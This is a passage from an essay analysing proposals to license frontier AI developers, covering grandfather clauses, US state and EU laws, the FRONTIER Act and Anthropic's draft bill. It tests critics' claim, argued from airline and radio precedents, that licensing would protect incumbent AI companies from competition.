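The census doesn't record who was exempt, so Han and Kleiner inferred exemptions from how long each person had probably been working. People who did badly after the law passed may also have left the occupation, making those who remained look better paid. Still, fairness requires only that a new law not leave existing practitioners worse off, and these figures suggest many of them gained.

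The prospect of such a gain affects what practitioners ask for. In Carollo and colleagues' model, associations want too long a course because it burdens their members less, and with a full exemption it doesn't burden them at all. Han and Kleiner give the example of American physical therapists, whose requirement rose from a bachelor's degree in the 1990s to a doctorate by about 2016, a change their national association promoted. So a clause that reduces opposition to a law can also give the people most likely to object that its test is too hard less reason to do so.

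Exempting existing practitioners also delays the benefit of a better test. When American medical training became stricter after the Flexner report of 1910, doctors already in practice did not have to meet the new standard, and some must have treated patients for another thirty years. Barring them all at once would have left many towns without a doctor. Requiring these doctors to pass a practical examination within a few years, with help for those who failed, could have protected patients sooner.

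An exemption is most likely to protect incumbents from competition when it has these features:

- **No expiry.** The airlines' certificates of 1938 had no end date, although the investments that justified them wore out within years.
- **No later inspection.** Owners of old power stations could avoid modern controls for as long as their repairs counted as maintenance.
- **A harder test for newcomers.** The maker of a new e-cigarette must show that selling it is appropriate for public health, which nobody had to show for a cigarette sold in 2007.

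## What kind of licence the frontier AI proposals describe

By late 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all had laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. None required developers to get a licence before releasing a model. Developers had to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and some of the laws provided for outside checks. The licensing proposals came mostly from 2023 and 2024, and none became law.

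A licence differs from a duty to publish, report or submit to an audit because the company has to wait for government approval. Under the other duties, it can go ahead unless officials act to stop the release. Four other details affect competition: whether the authority can refuse a qualified applicant because the market has enough suppliers, who sets and checks the standard, who is exempt, and what happens to models already in use.

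### Proposals that require permission

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), published two months after the Senate hearing of May 2023, set out an academic design for licensing. Several of the people who wrote it worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A developer would need a licence to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it, and would have to keep meeting safety standards to retain the licence.

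They also suggested a licence for developing such models, because thieves might steal a model, or its developer might use it internally, before its release. The licence could require a risk assessment before each new training run and protection against theft. Similarly, American rules require the builder of an experimental aircraft to get a special certificate even to test it.

This is a form of safety certification, because the government would have no reason to count existing developers. Companies, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives would help write the standards, and outside experts would test the models. Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing only for the riskiest activities and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, which would reduce the burden on newcomers without lowering the standard.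 They did not propose a grandfather clause. A developer that learned something important about a model after releasing it would have to assess the risks again.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a shorter plan in September 2023. It proposes an independent body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, handling data and reporting incidents. The plan would also let injured people sue, an approach Hawley had said at the May hearing he preferred to a new agency.

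The Hawley-Blumenthal framework uses both "register" and "license". The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* interprets the framework as requiring companies to apply for and receive a licence, which fits the framework's reference to audits of companies seeking licences. Unlike Altman's proposal, the framework has no exemption for small companies, so a start-up selling facial recognition would need a licence too. It gives GPT-4, which was already on sale, as an example of a covered model.

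In 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have barred a company from deploying an advanced AI system unless the company took part in a federal testing programme, but it did not set a score that the system had to reach.

In 2024 the AI Now Institute examined what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. It attributed the agency's power to its control of a single step, the approval of new drugs. AI has no equally obvious step to control. A law covering every company that builds AI for its own use would treat Walmart as an AI company, but a law covering only sales would miss a dangerous model that its developer kept for itself.

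AI Now also warned against copying the FDA's funding model. By one estimate, 65 per cent of the agency's work depends on fees from the companies that apply for approval. The agency negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and regularly reports to the companies on how it has spent the money and whether it has met its deadlines.

### Permission without a licensing law

In 2026 the US government held back some models, using powers that Congress had not designed for AI. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported. On 12 June the government used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that this in practice forced Anthropic to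 withdraw the model from everyone, and that it amounted to "a de facto licensing regime".

Bullock, a legal researcher who favours federal AI safety law, objected that the company had no due process. Aircraft makers under the 1926 law had written requirements and a prompt hearing, but an AI company in June 2026 had no published standard to meet and could only guess what would satisfy the officials. The order also applied to Fable 5 even though it was already in use, whereas a grandfather clause would have exempted it.

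### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. California and New York place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York also requires them to register.

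Each company writes its own framework. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and other large developers already followed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that copied industry practice had become law. Bullock reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a brief framework in general terms. A law that xAI can satisfy this easily is unlikely to keep out competitors, but it may not restrain xAI much either.

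Illinois also requires an annual independent audit starting in 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding, because Illinois gave no agency clear power to write rules for them. The law requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which offer little guidance in a field this new.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer can start selling the model without the Commission's approval. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever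 is higher.

Models on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. Newer models had to comply from the start, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026, so in practice the older ones gain about a year. By then they will be well behind the best models, so the delay is worth little.

### The bills before Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated over several months. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill has three sponsors from each party and went to two committees in July. The bill covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as the company grows.

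| Company | Size over the past three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continually |

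A company moves up only if it passes both the revenue and the spending figure. A start-up that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would not need a verifier. This is generous to newcomers but hard to defend on safety grounds, because having few customers does not make a model less dangerous. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. An earlier AI bill in the U.S. Congress included the principle that new requirements should "not bar new entrants". The FRONTIER Act goes further by setting figures for who is exempt.

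The registration clause resembles a licence in that a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current statement on file. But the statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and the company pays a fee to cover administrative costs. Officials can't refuse a properly completed statement under the clause because they dislike the model. Hoover was in much the same position with radio stations before 1927.

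The only real licence in the bill is for the verifiers, the private organisations that assess very large developers. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It can lose the licence if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

The verifier can't veto a release. Bullock could not tell from an earlier draft of the bill what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. The July version still deals with most such findings through reports. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

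The government could stop a model only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary of Commerce made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. No federal official could use any other power to restrict a model on these grounds. The bill would also replace the three state laws' rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

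Anthropic called in June 2026 for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft has a similar threshold for harm and a similar system of outside evaluators, whom developers could pay as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

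The differences make the draft weaker. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking the model might do, but not the harm from leaving it available. Hashim found some provisions stronger than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on company security.

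Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also promised to revise the draft. In 2023 critics feared that AI companies would ask for a licence their rivals could not get, but this draft contained no licence for developers. Its critics complained instead that it would make the government's job too hard.

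On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Like a licence, the plan would require proof first, but the companies would agree on the rules themselves. It also resembles the airlines' 1971 agreement to cut flights, although that agreement limited how much the companies sold rather than how capable their products were.

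### How the proposals compare

No proposal or law in the table lets an authority refuse a licence to a qualified developer because the market already has enough developers, so the table omits that feature.

| Proposal or law | Licence for developers? | Who sets and checks the standard | Who is exempt | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, for release and perhaps development | Government, with outside experts | All but the riskiest activities | New assessment if new risks appear |
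| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Yes | Independent oversight body | No exemption by size | Apparently covered |
| FDA model, as AI Now describes it | Yes, before sale | Government agency | Depends on how the law defines the market | Agency could order a recall |
| California and New York laws | No | Each developer writes its own framework | Smaller companies, from the main duties | No release report unless substantially modified |
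| Illinois law | No | Developer's framework, with a paid outside auditor | Smaller companies, from the main duties | No release report unless substantially modified |
| EU AI Act | No | European Commission | Less powerful models, from the heavier duties | Until August 2027 to comply |
| FRONTIER Act | No, only for verifiers | Commerce Department, with licensed private verifiers | Depends on revenue and spending | No release report unless substantially modified |
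| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | No | Self-certified evaluators; a court decides on blocking | Models that are not frontier AI | Court could restrict their use |
| Altman and Brockman, 2026 | No, an agreement | The companies | Companies that don't join | Limits concern future models |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a public need test in its definition of acceptable safety, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new model that would bring its users $10 billion in benefits, with an expected catastrophic loss of $2 billion, would pass. But if a rival already sells an equally good model, most of those users would be served anyway, and the new model might add only $1 billion in benefits. A verifier that counted only the added benefits would fail it, for much the same reason that the Civil Aeronautics Board refused a second airline.

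The bill refers to the model's own benefits and doesn't mention rivals, so a verifier should probably count the full $10 billion. Since a failed assessment wouldn't normally stop a release, the danger to a newcomer is small under the present bill. It would be much greater if Congress turned the assessment into a licence and kept the same definition.

Latecomers could also argue that their models add little danger because rivals' models already offer criminals the same help. Anderljung and colleagues would accept a version of this argument, since they count a capability as dangerous only if it significantly increases the risk of harm. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer disregard information that people can find elsewhere in public, but not if the only other source is another AI model.

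### Old models and paid inspectors

The American laws and the FRONTIER Act contain a mild grandfather clause, which requires a developer to publish a release report only for a new or substantially modified model. But under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's safety framework must still cover all its frontier models, and an emergency order can apply to an old one. The exemption also belongs to the model, whereas the airlines' 1938 certificates belonged to the company. Few customers will want a 2025 model by 2030, so an exemption for one will matter little by then.

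Much still depends on what counts as a substantial modification. The government sued the owners of old power stations over a similar question. The bill gives officials 180 days to write criteria. It also adds the computing used in later modifications to that used in the original training, so a developer can't stay below 10²⁶ operations by enlarging an old model bit by bit.

A threshold can also work as a temporary grandfather clause. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations for its reporting rules. AI Now noted that this was just above the figure for the largest model then in use, so the rules covered none of the existing systems. A company launching a larger model would have had duties that the owners of existing models did not, though those owners were the companies most likely to launch one.

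Delegated checking appears in more of the AI proposals than any other feature of the older schemes. Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all rely on private inspectors hired by the developer. These inspectors would be more independent than Boeing's in-house unit, because they would work for separate organisations. But those organisations would have only a few possible clients and couldn't easily afford to lose one.

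Of the proposals, the FRONTIER Act has the strongest protection against lenient assessments. The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't have it softened first, and the verifier can lose its licence for poor work. Lawsuits would add little discipline, because people injured in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The government would therefore need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad assessment.

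## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

No American law requires AI developers to get a licence, but critics still use history to argue against such a law. On 2 December 2026 two Axios journalists wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "begging" for limits on competition. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted them and said that perhaps the companies "just want regulation to cement their market position".

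In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, September 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson used the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning. He correctly noted that the board never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years. He explained this by arguing that companies take over an agency when they can't repeal the law behind it, but that explanation is wrong because the airlines had wanted the law.

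### Which precedents the critics use

The economist Joshua Gans wrote about Altman's proposal the day after the Senate hearing of May 2023. He expected a licence to discourage investment in start-ups and push the successful ones to sell themselves to companies that already had one. He thought drug approval had done this to biotechnology firms, which often sell themselves to large pharmaceutical companies.

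Suppose a start-up has a model that would be worth $1 billion with a licence. Applying costs $100 million, and three applications in ten fail, so the start-up is worth $600 million on average if it applies. A rival whose licence covers all its models could buy the start-up for $650 million and own a product worth $1 billion. If every new model needs its own approval, as every new drug does, the buyer must get the model approved too, and gains only if it is more likely to win approval or can more easily fund the wait.

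Scott Lincicome wrote in The Dispatch's *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation* that incumbents have a very long history of demanding regulation, and that their demands might be the worst reason to regulate AI.

Tom Wheeler used radio as a precedent against licensing AI. He chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the successor to the Federal Radio Commission, from 2013 to 2017, when it oversaw more than three million licences. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), he wrote that spectrum licensing had enriched incumbents and that broadcasters had gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop their licence duties. He still favoured an AI agency, but one that would enforce standards on every developer instead of licensing a few.

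Wheeler also pointed out that AI models are not scarce like the airwaves, because anyone can download an open-source one. This weakens his own comparison. A television licence was valuable because nobody else could use the channel, but an AI licence keeps out fewer rivals if good models are free to download.

In their June 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor treated licensing as a form of non-proliferation, with nuclear weapons rather than an earlier industry as the precedent. They argued that governments couldn't enforce licensing as training became cheaper, and that it would concentrate the market in a few companies. Both claims could be true, though they seem to conflict, because a rule that governments couldn't enforce might still keep out honest start-ups that obeyed it while criminals ignored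 it.

In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle, who named the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, cites a sixteenth-century example. To regulate and censor the press, Queen Elizabeth I gave transferable printing rights to a member of a printing guild. The guild member's position resembles that of a licensed AI company. But the Crown's purpose has little in common with preventing biological attacks, so the case is better evidence of who profits from a licence than of whether the government has a good reason to require one.

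In Hardcore Software, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, drew a different lesson from the telephone company AT&T. He thought companies usually ask for regulation out of hubris, believing they have a huge lead and know where the technology is going. In 1982 AT&T settled an antitrust case by giving up its local networks and keeping long-distance calls. It treated mobile phones as an afterthought and bet on the wrong business.

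Of these examples, only radio and airlines involved an entry licence for companies competing in a modern market. Drug approval is a safety test, and AT&T's settlement was not a licence.

### The argument in four steps

Together, the critics' case amounts to roughly this:

1. Leading AI companies asked for licensing.
2. Licensing that incumbents ask for usually protects them from competition.
3. Frontier AI resembles the earlier cases in the ways that matter.
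4. So licensing frontier AI would probably protect the incumbents.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it is fairly modest. It doesn't say that licensing would do more harm than good.

### Did the companies ask?

Several AI executives endorsed licensing in 2023, including Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who compared it to a driving test. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said only that AI was "too important not to regulate", which commits Google to much less.

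In 2026 the companies mostly asked for something other than licensing. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI called for international technical standards under American leadership. But the bill Anthropic showed lawmakers did not include a licence for developers, and Altman had told Congress in June that he opposed any requirement for approval before release.

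Some of the industry's money went into fighting regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes AI super PACs, campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums, as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the spending tracked in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive or investors in OpenAI. Together with another network, Public First, it spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a losing candidate who had written an AI bill in New York.

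Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

The election spending doesn't prove that OpenAI's 2023 request was insincere or that its position has reversed, because a company can oppose state laws and still want a federal licence. Carmakers endorsed a national fuel standard in 2009 partly to avoid a different rule in each state. But showing that the two positions are compatible doesn't show that anyone is asking for licensing in 2026. The first premise is true of a few leading companies in 2023 but misleading about the industry now.

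People with no AI company to protect have also asked for licensing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for a pause in AI development, and the youth group Encode Justice backed a tiered federal licence in the institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, asked Congress for a new expert agency, though an agency need not issue licences. If Congress did license AI, these groups might be more responsible for it than OpenAI.

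### Does asking lead to protection?

Some good examples support the second premise. The airlines wanted the 1938 Act and then had no new trunk competitor for forty years. North Carolina's dentists complained about cheap teeth whitening, and their board drove the whiteners out. But critics tend to choose cases by how they turned out, so these examples can't justify the word "usually" in the premise.

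The precedents also mix entry licences with safety certificates. Aviation executives asked for federal safety rules too, and the pilots' licences that followed kept few people out. None of the main AI proposals would let officials refuse a qualified developer on the grounds that the market already has enough developers. Airline route licences are therefore weaker evidence about AI than pilots' licences.

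Safety tests can still favour established companies. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes one way this might happen. The first companies in a new market gain political influence first, so they can lobby for standards that fit their own technology when a newcomer arrives with a different one. Newcomers who foresee this will copy the incumbents' approach, and better approaches may go unexplored.

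Suppose the leading AI models all write out their reasoning in words, and the licence requires inspectors to read it. A newcomer builds a model that reasons without words and is just as safe by every other measure. The newcomer is refused a licence, although nobody set a limit on the number of developers. The requirement might still be sensible, because inspectors may have no other reliable way to see what a model is doing. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the incumbents had proposed the rule for safety or for profit.

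An essay in Lawfare observes that any compliance burden hurts small start-ups more than large incumbents, so an objection to AI rules that relies on this alone would count against almost any law. Gans preferred registration, with companies liable for the harm they cause, but liability also affects large and small companies differently. A large company can survive a $500 million judgment that would bankrupt a start-up, though the start-up may take more risks because it has so little to lose. A critic of licensing therefore has to show that it would favour incumbents more than the likely alternative would.

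The incumbents might also lose control of the regulator to other groups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. It expects many other groups to try to influence an AI regulator, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose incomes AI threatens. The obvious precedent is the truck-weight limits Stigler studied, which railroads and farmers fought over. A licensing agency under pressure from the professions could refuse to license any company's legal or medical models, including OpenAI's.

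The second premise is more plausible if narrowed to the claim that demanding safety tests tend to favour large, familiar companies. But that is true whether or not the companies asked for the tests. Established drug companies fought the 1962 law and still had an advantage under it. The first premise then adds very little, and critics would do better to discuss what the test costs than who proposed it.

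### Is AI like the earlier industries?

The answer depends on which feature of the industry we compare.

| Condition | Earlier cases | Frontier AI in 2026 | Would licensing protect incumbents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural limit on numbers | Radio had one; airline routes mostly didn't | None | Less likely |
| Number of firms | 732 radio stations; 16 trunk airlines | A handful at the frontier | More likely |
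| Cost of entry without a licence | Low enough for ex-pilots to start airlines | Very high | Less likely at first |
| Competitors the licence can't reach | Local butchers, but no foreign airlines on domestic routes | Open-weight and foreign models | Less likely |
| Harm to people who aren't customers | Little from an extra airline; much from diseased cattle | Possibly very large | No direct effect |
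| Regulator's dependence on the firms | Heavy at Boeing | Heavy | More likely |

AI has no equivalent of radio interference, because two companies can sell similar models without making either one worse. Officials therefore have no technical reason to close the market, which would be the best excuse for an entry licence. A government could still invent a limit, as it did with airlines.

With so few companies, each has more to gain from lobbying and less need to rely on others. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* adds that a handful of firms control the chips and data, and that incumbents often write AI regulation. The comparison with the sixteen airlines looks fair on this point.

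The cost of computing power is harder to interpret. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls access to computing power a main obstacle for new frontier companies. Economists usually worry that a licence will exclude firms that could otherwise enter, but few could enter today even without one. Econlib replied that capital costs make entry difficult and regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible". That claim depends on how demanding the licence would be, so we need numbers to assess it.

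Suppose training a frontier model costs $1 billion and a licence costs $20 million. The licence adds 2 per cent to the cost of training, which would rarely stop anyone who could raise $1 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay reports that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If the cost of training the frontier model fell at the same rate, after seven years a company could train an equally capable one for about $23 million, and the licence would add 88 per cent.

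The effect on newcomers would depend largely on the threshold. If Congress required a licence for any model that used more than a fixed amount of computing power, better training methods would let newcomers reach the old level of capability without needing a licence. They would still need one if Congress set the threshold by capability, which Altman said in 2023 that he preferred. A capability threshold makes more sense for safety, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if it was cheap to train. But it would also do more to keep out small companies as costs fall.

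A company that matched today's best model seven years from now might not be much of a rival, because the leading models would have improved in the meantime. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* considers what would happen if progress from larger training runs slowed. More companies could then catch up, and the industry might become less concentrated. Incumbents would gain most from a licence in that situation, so a request made then would deserve much more suspicion than Altman's did in 2023.

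Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. By late 2026 the best of these models were Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. The Civil Aeronautics Board never faced such foreign competition, since a foreign airline couldn't legally carry passengers between Chicago and Salt Lake City. Wheeler compared unlicensed AI to pirate radio. His agency shut down one pirate station that was an ordinary laptop connected to a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. But a pirate station reaches only its neighbourhood and reveals its location whenever it broadcasts, while a downloaded model isn't confined to one area and doesn't reveal where it is running.

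A licence might therefore put the companies that have one at a disadvantage, much as e-cigarette makers complained of losing sales to illegal products while their own waited for approval. Banks and hospitals would probably still avoid unlicensed models, so the leading companies might be well protected in the most profitable part of the market but hardly at all in the rest. The government could also try to ban the publication of model weights, which would protect the closed companies more, but a licensing law need not include such a ban.

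AI differs from airline routes most in the harm it could do to outsiders. If a second airline on a route went bankrupt, the losses fell mostly on its owners, staff and ticket-holders. The victims of an AI-assisted biological attack might never have used the model. That makes the case for compulsory testing stronger than the airlines' case for closing their routes to competitors, but it doesn't make the test cheaper for a start-up, so a licence could protect incumbents as well as the public.

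The comparison best supports the critics on the regulator's need for the companies' knowledge. An AI regulator would depend on developers at least as much as the FAA depended on Boeing. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology companies restrict access to the data that regulators and researchers need. Callander, summarising his work with H. Li, adds that firms hoping to profit from AI are reluctant to reveal its dangers, and that more competition makes this worse. So opening the market to more companies could leave the regulator knowing less about each one.

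AI may also be harder to test than an aircraft. Approval regulation requires companies to run experiments before the government decides whether to allow a product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) find in *An FDA for AI?* that this approach would fit frontier AI badly if regulators applied it simplistically. An aircraft is a definite product with familiar ways of failing, but a developer can modify an AI model after approval, and nobody has a complete list of what might go wrong.

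On the third premise, frontier AI resembles the protected industries in having few firms and a regulator that depends on them. It differs in having no natural limit, very high entry costs and competitors that a licence would not cover. I don't expect these factors to cancel out exactly, and the balance could change within a few years as training costs fall.

### What studies of AI lobbying have found

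If AI companies were mainly seeking barriers against competitors, people who watch them closely should have noticed. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked AI policy experts about this in 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024. The experts were mostly in the United States and included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks.

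Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said that building regulatory barriers "just simply doesn’t apply when we’re talking about billion-dollar training runs". The other thought AI companies had no reason to build them before they had a successful commercial product, an argument that is much weaker now. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

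In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important means of influence. Companies set the agenda by deciding which risks officials discuss, or by warning that regulation would let China win. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10.

The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues chose it partly by convenience. They contacted no one who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules written for such systems, so the experts were partly predicting what companies would do. Still, few of them complained about barriers to entry, though they had every opportunity to do so.

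In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape, and both are arguments for weaker rules.

Birhane and colleagues define capture much more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do, since they include companies ignoring copyright or privacy law. None of their 27 mechanisms is specifically a request for stricter rules, so the study was unlikely to find many such requests. Identifying the mechanisms also took a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 articles they had identified no mechanism in common until they discussed it. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

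*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, looking for one form of corporate influence, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. This is evidence against companies using written comments in this way, but it doesn't show whose comments changed the rules. Companies that can meet officials in person also may not need to cite sources in written comments.

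All three studies fit West's fear of empty rules better than Mostaque's fear of closed markets. But Congress has not come close to passing a licensing law, so companies have had little chance to lobby over the details of one. Meat inspection became most useful to the large packers when they could bargain over particular clauses.

### Motive, effect and truth

Critics often move between three conclusions: that the companies asked for licensing out of self-interest, that licensing would protect them from competition, and that the dangers they warn about are not real. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

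To show that the companies had a selfish motive, we would need evidence of what they expected and wanted, such as internal messages or early drafts of their proposals. It would also help to know whether they supported rules that would be more expensive for them than for their rivals. Econlib infers Altman's motive from OpenAI's incentive to make profits, but every company has that incentive, including those that opposed licensing. Yandle is more careful, writing that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic" but could also be profitable.

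Companies can have selfish motives other than keeping out rivals. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), talking about extinction makes their products sound powerful, attracts investment, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. One of Wei's interviewees thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend as much. Another believed that some companies sincerely put public safety first.

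The evidence about a licensing law's effect on competition would be much the same whoever proposed it. Before the law passes, we can estimate what the test would cost, who would be exempt and how many companies are close to entering. Afterwards, we can count new developers and compare prices with those in countries that chose a different rule. Even if the law protected existing companies from competition, that would not settle whether it was a mistake. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that competition affects the risk of unsafe AI in several ways. For instance, companies in a close race may spend less time on testing.

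We can't tell from either conclusion whether the dangers are real. Philip Morris had an obvious commercial reason to support tobacco regulation in 2009, and cigarettes cause cancer. The big meatpackers gained from the 1906 law, but their plants had been unsanitary, with workers spitting on the floors.

An interested party's warning does deserve less weight. Suppose other evidence puts the chance that a danger is real at 10 per cent, and then a company warns us about it. If the company would have been equally likely to warn us whether or not the danger was real, our estimate should stay at 10 per cent rather than fall to zero.

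The estimate should fall only if companies are more likely to warn of false dangers than real ones. They may be, since tobacco companies spent decades denying a real danger. If a company would warn 60 per cent of the time when the danger was imaginary and 30 per cent of the time when it was real, our estimate should fall to about 5 per cent. But a critic who argues this needs evidence about how AI companies behave, which examples from aviation and radio don't provide.

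Some critics treat the questions separately. In the R Street Institute's extract from his article, Lincicome gives separate reasons for doubting that AI threatens humanity, such as the objections of technologists. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, distrusts the companies but still wants regulation, and argues against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in a comment on *AI regulation is unsafe* that people who want rules against extinction risk already know that regulation often ends in capture. They can accept the critics' history and still think extinction risk is worse than capture.

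Evidence about the dangers has to come from what the models can do in tests, how they behave when nobody seems to be watching, and what has gone wrong in use. The companies hold much of this evidence, which is a good reason to let outsiders run their own tests, whatever the companies' motives were in 2023.
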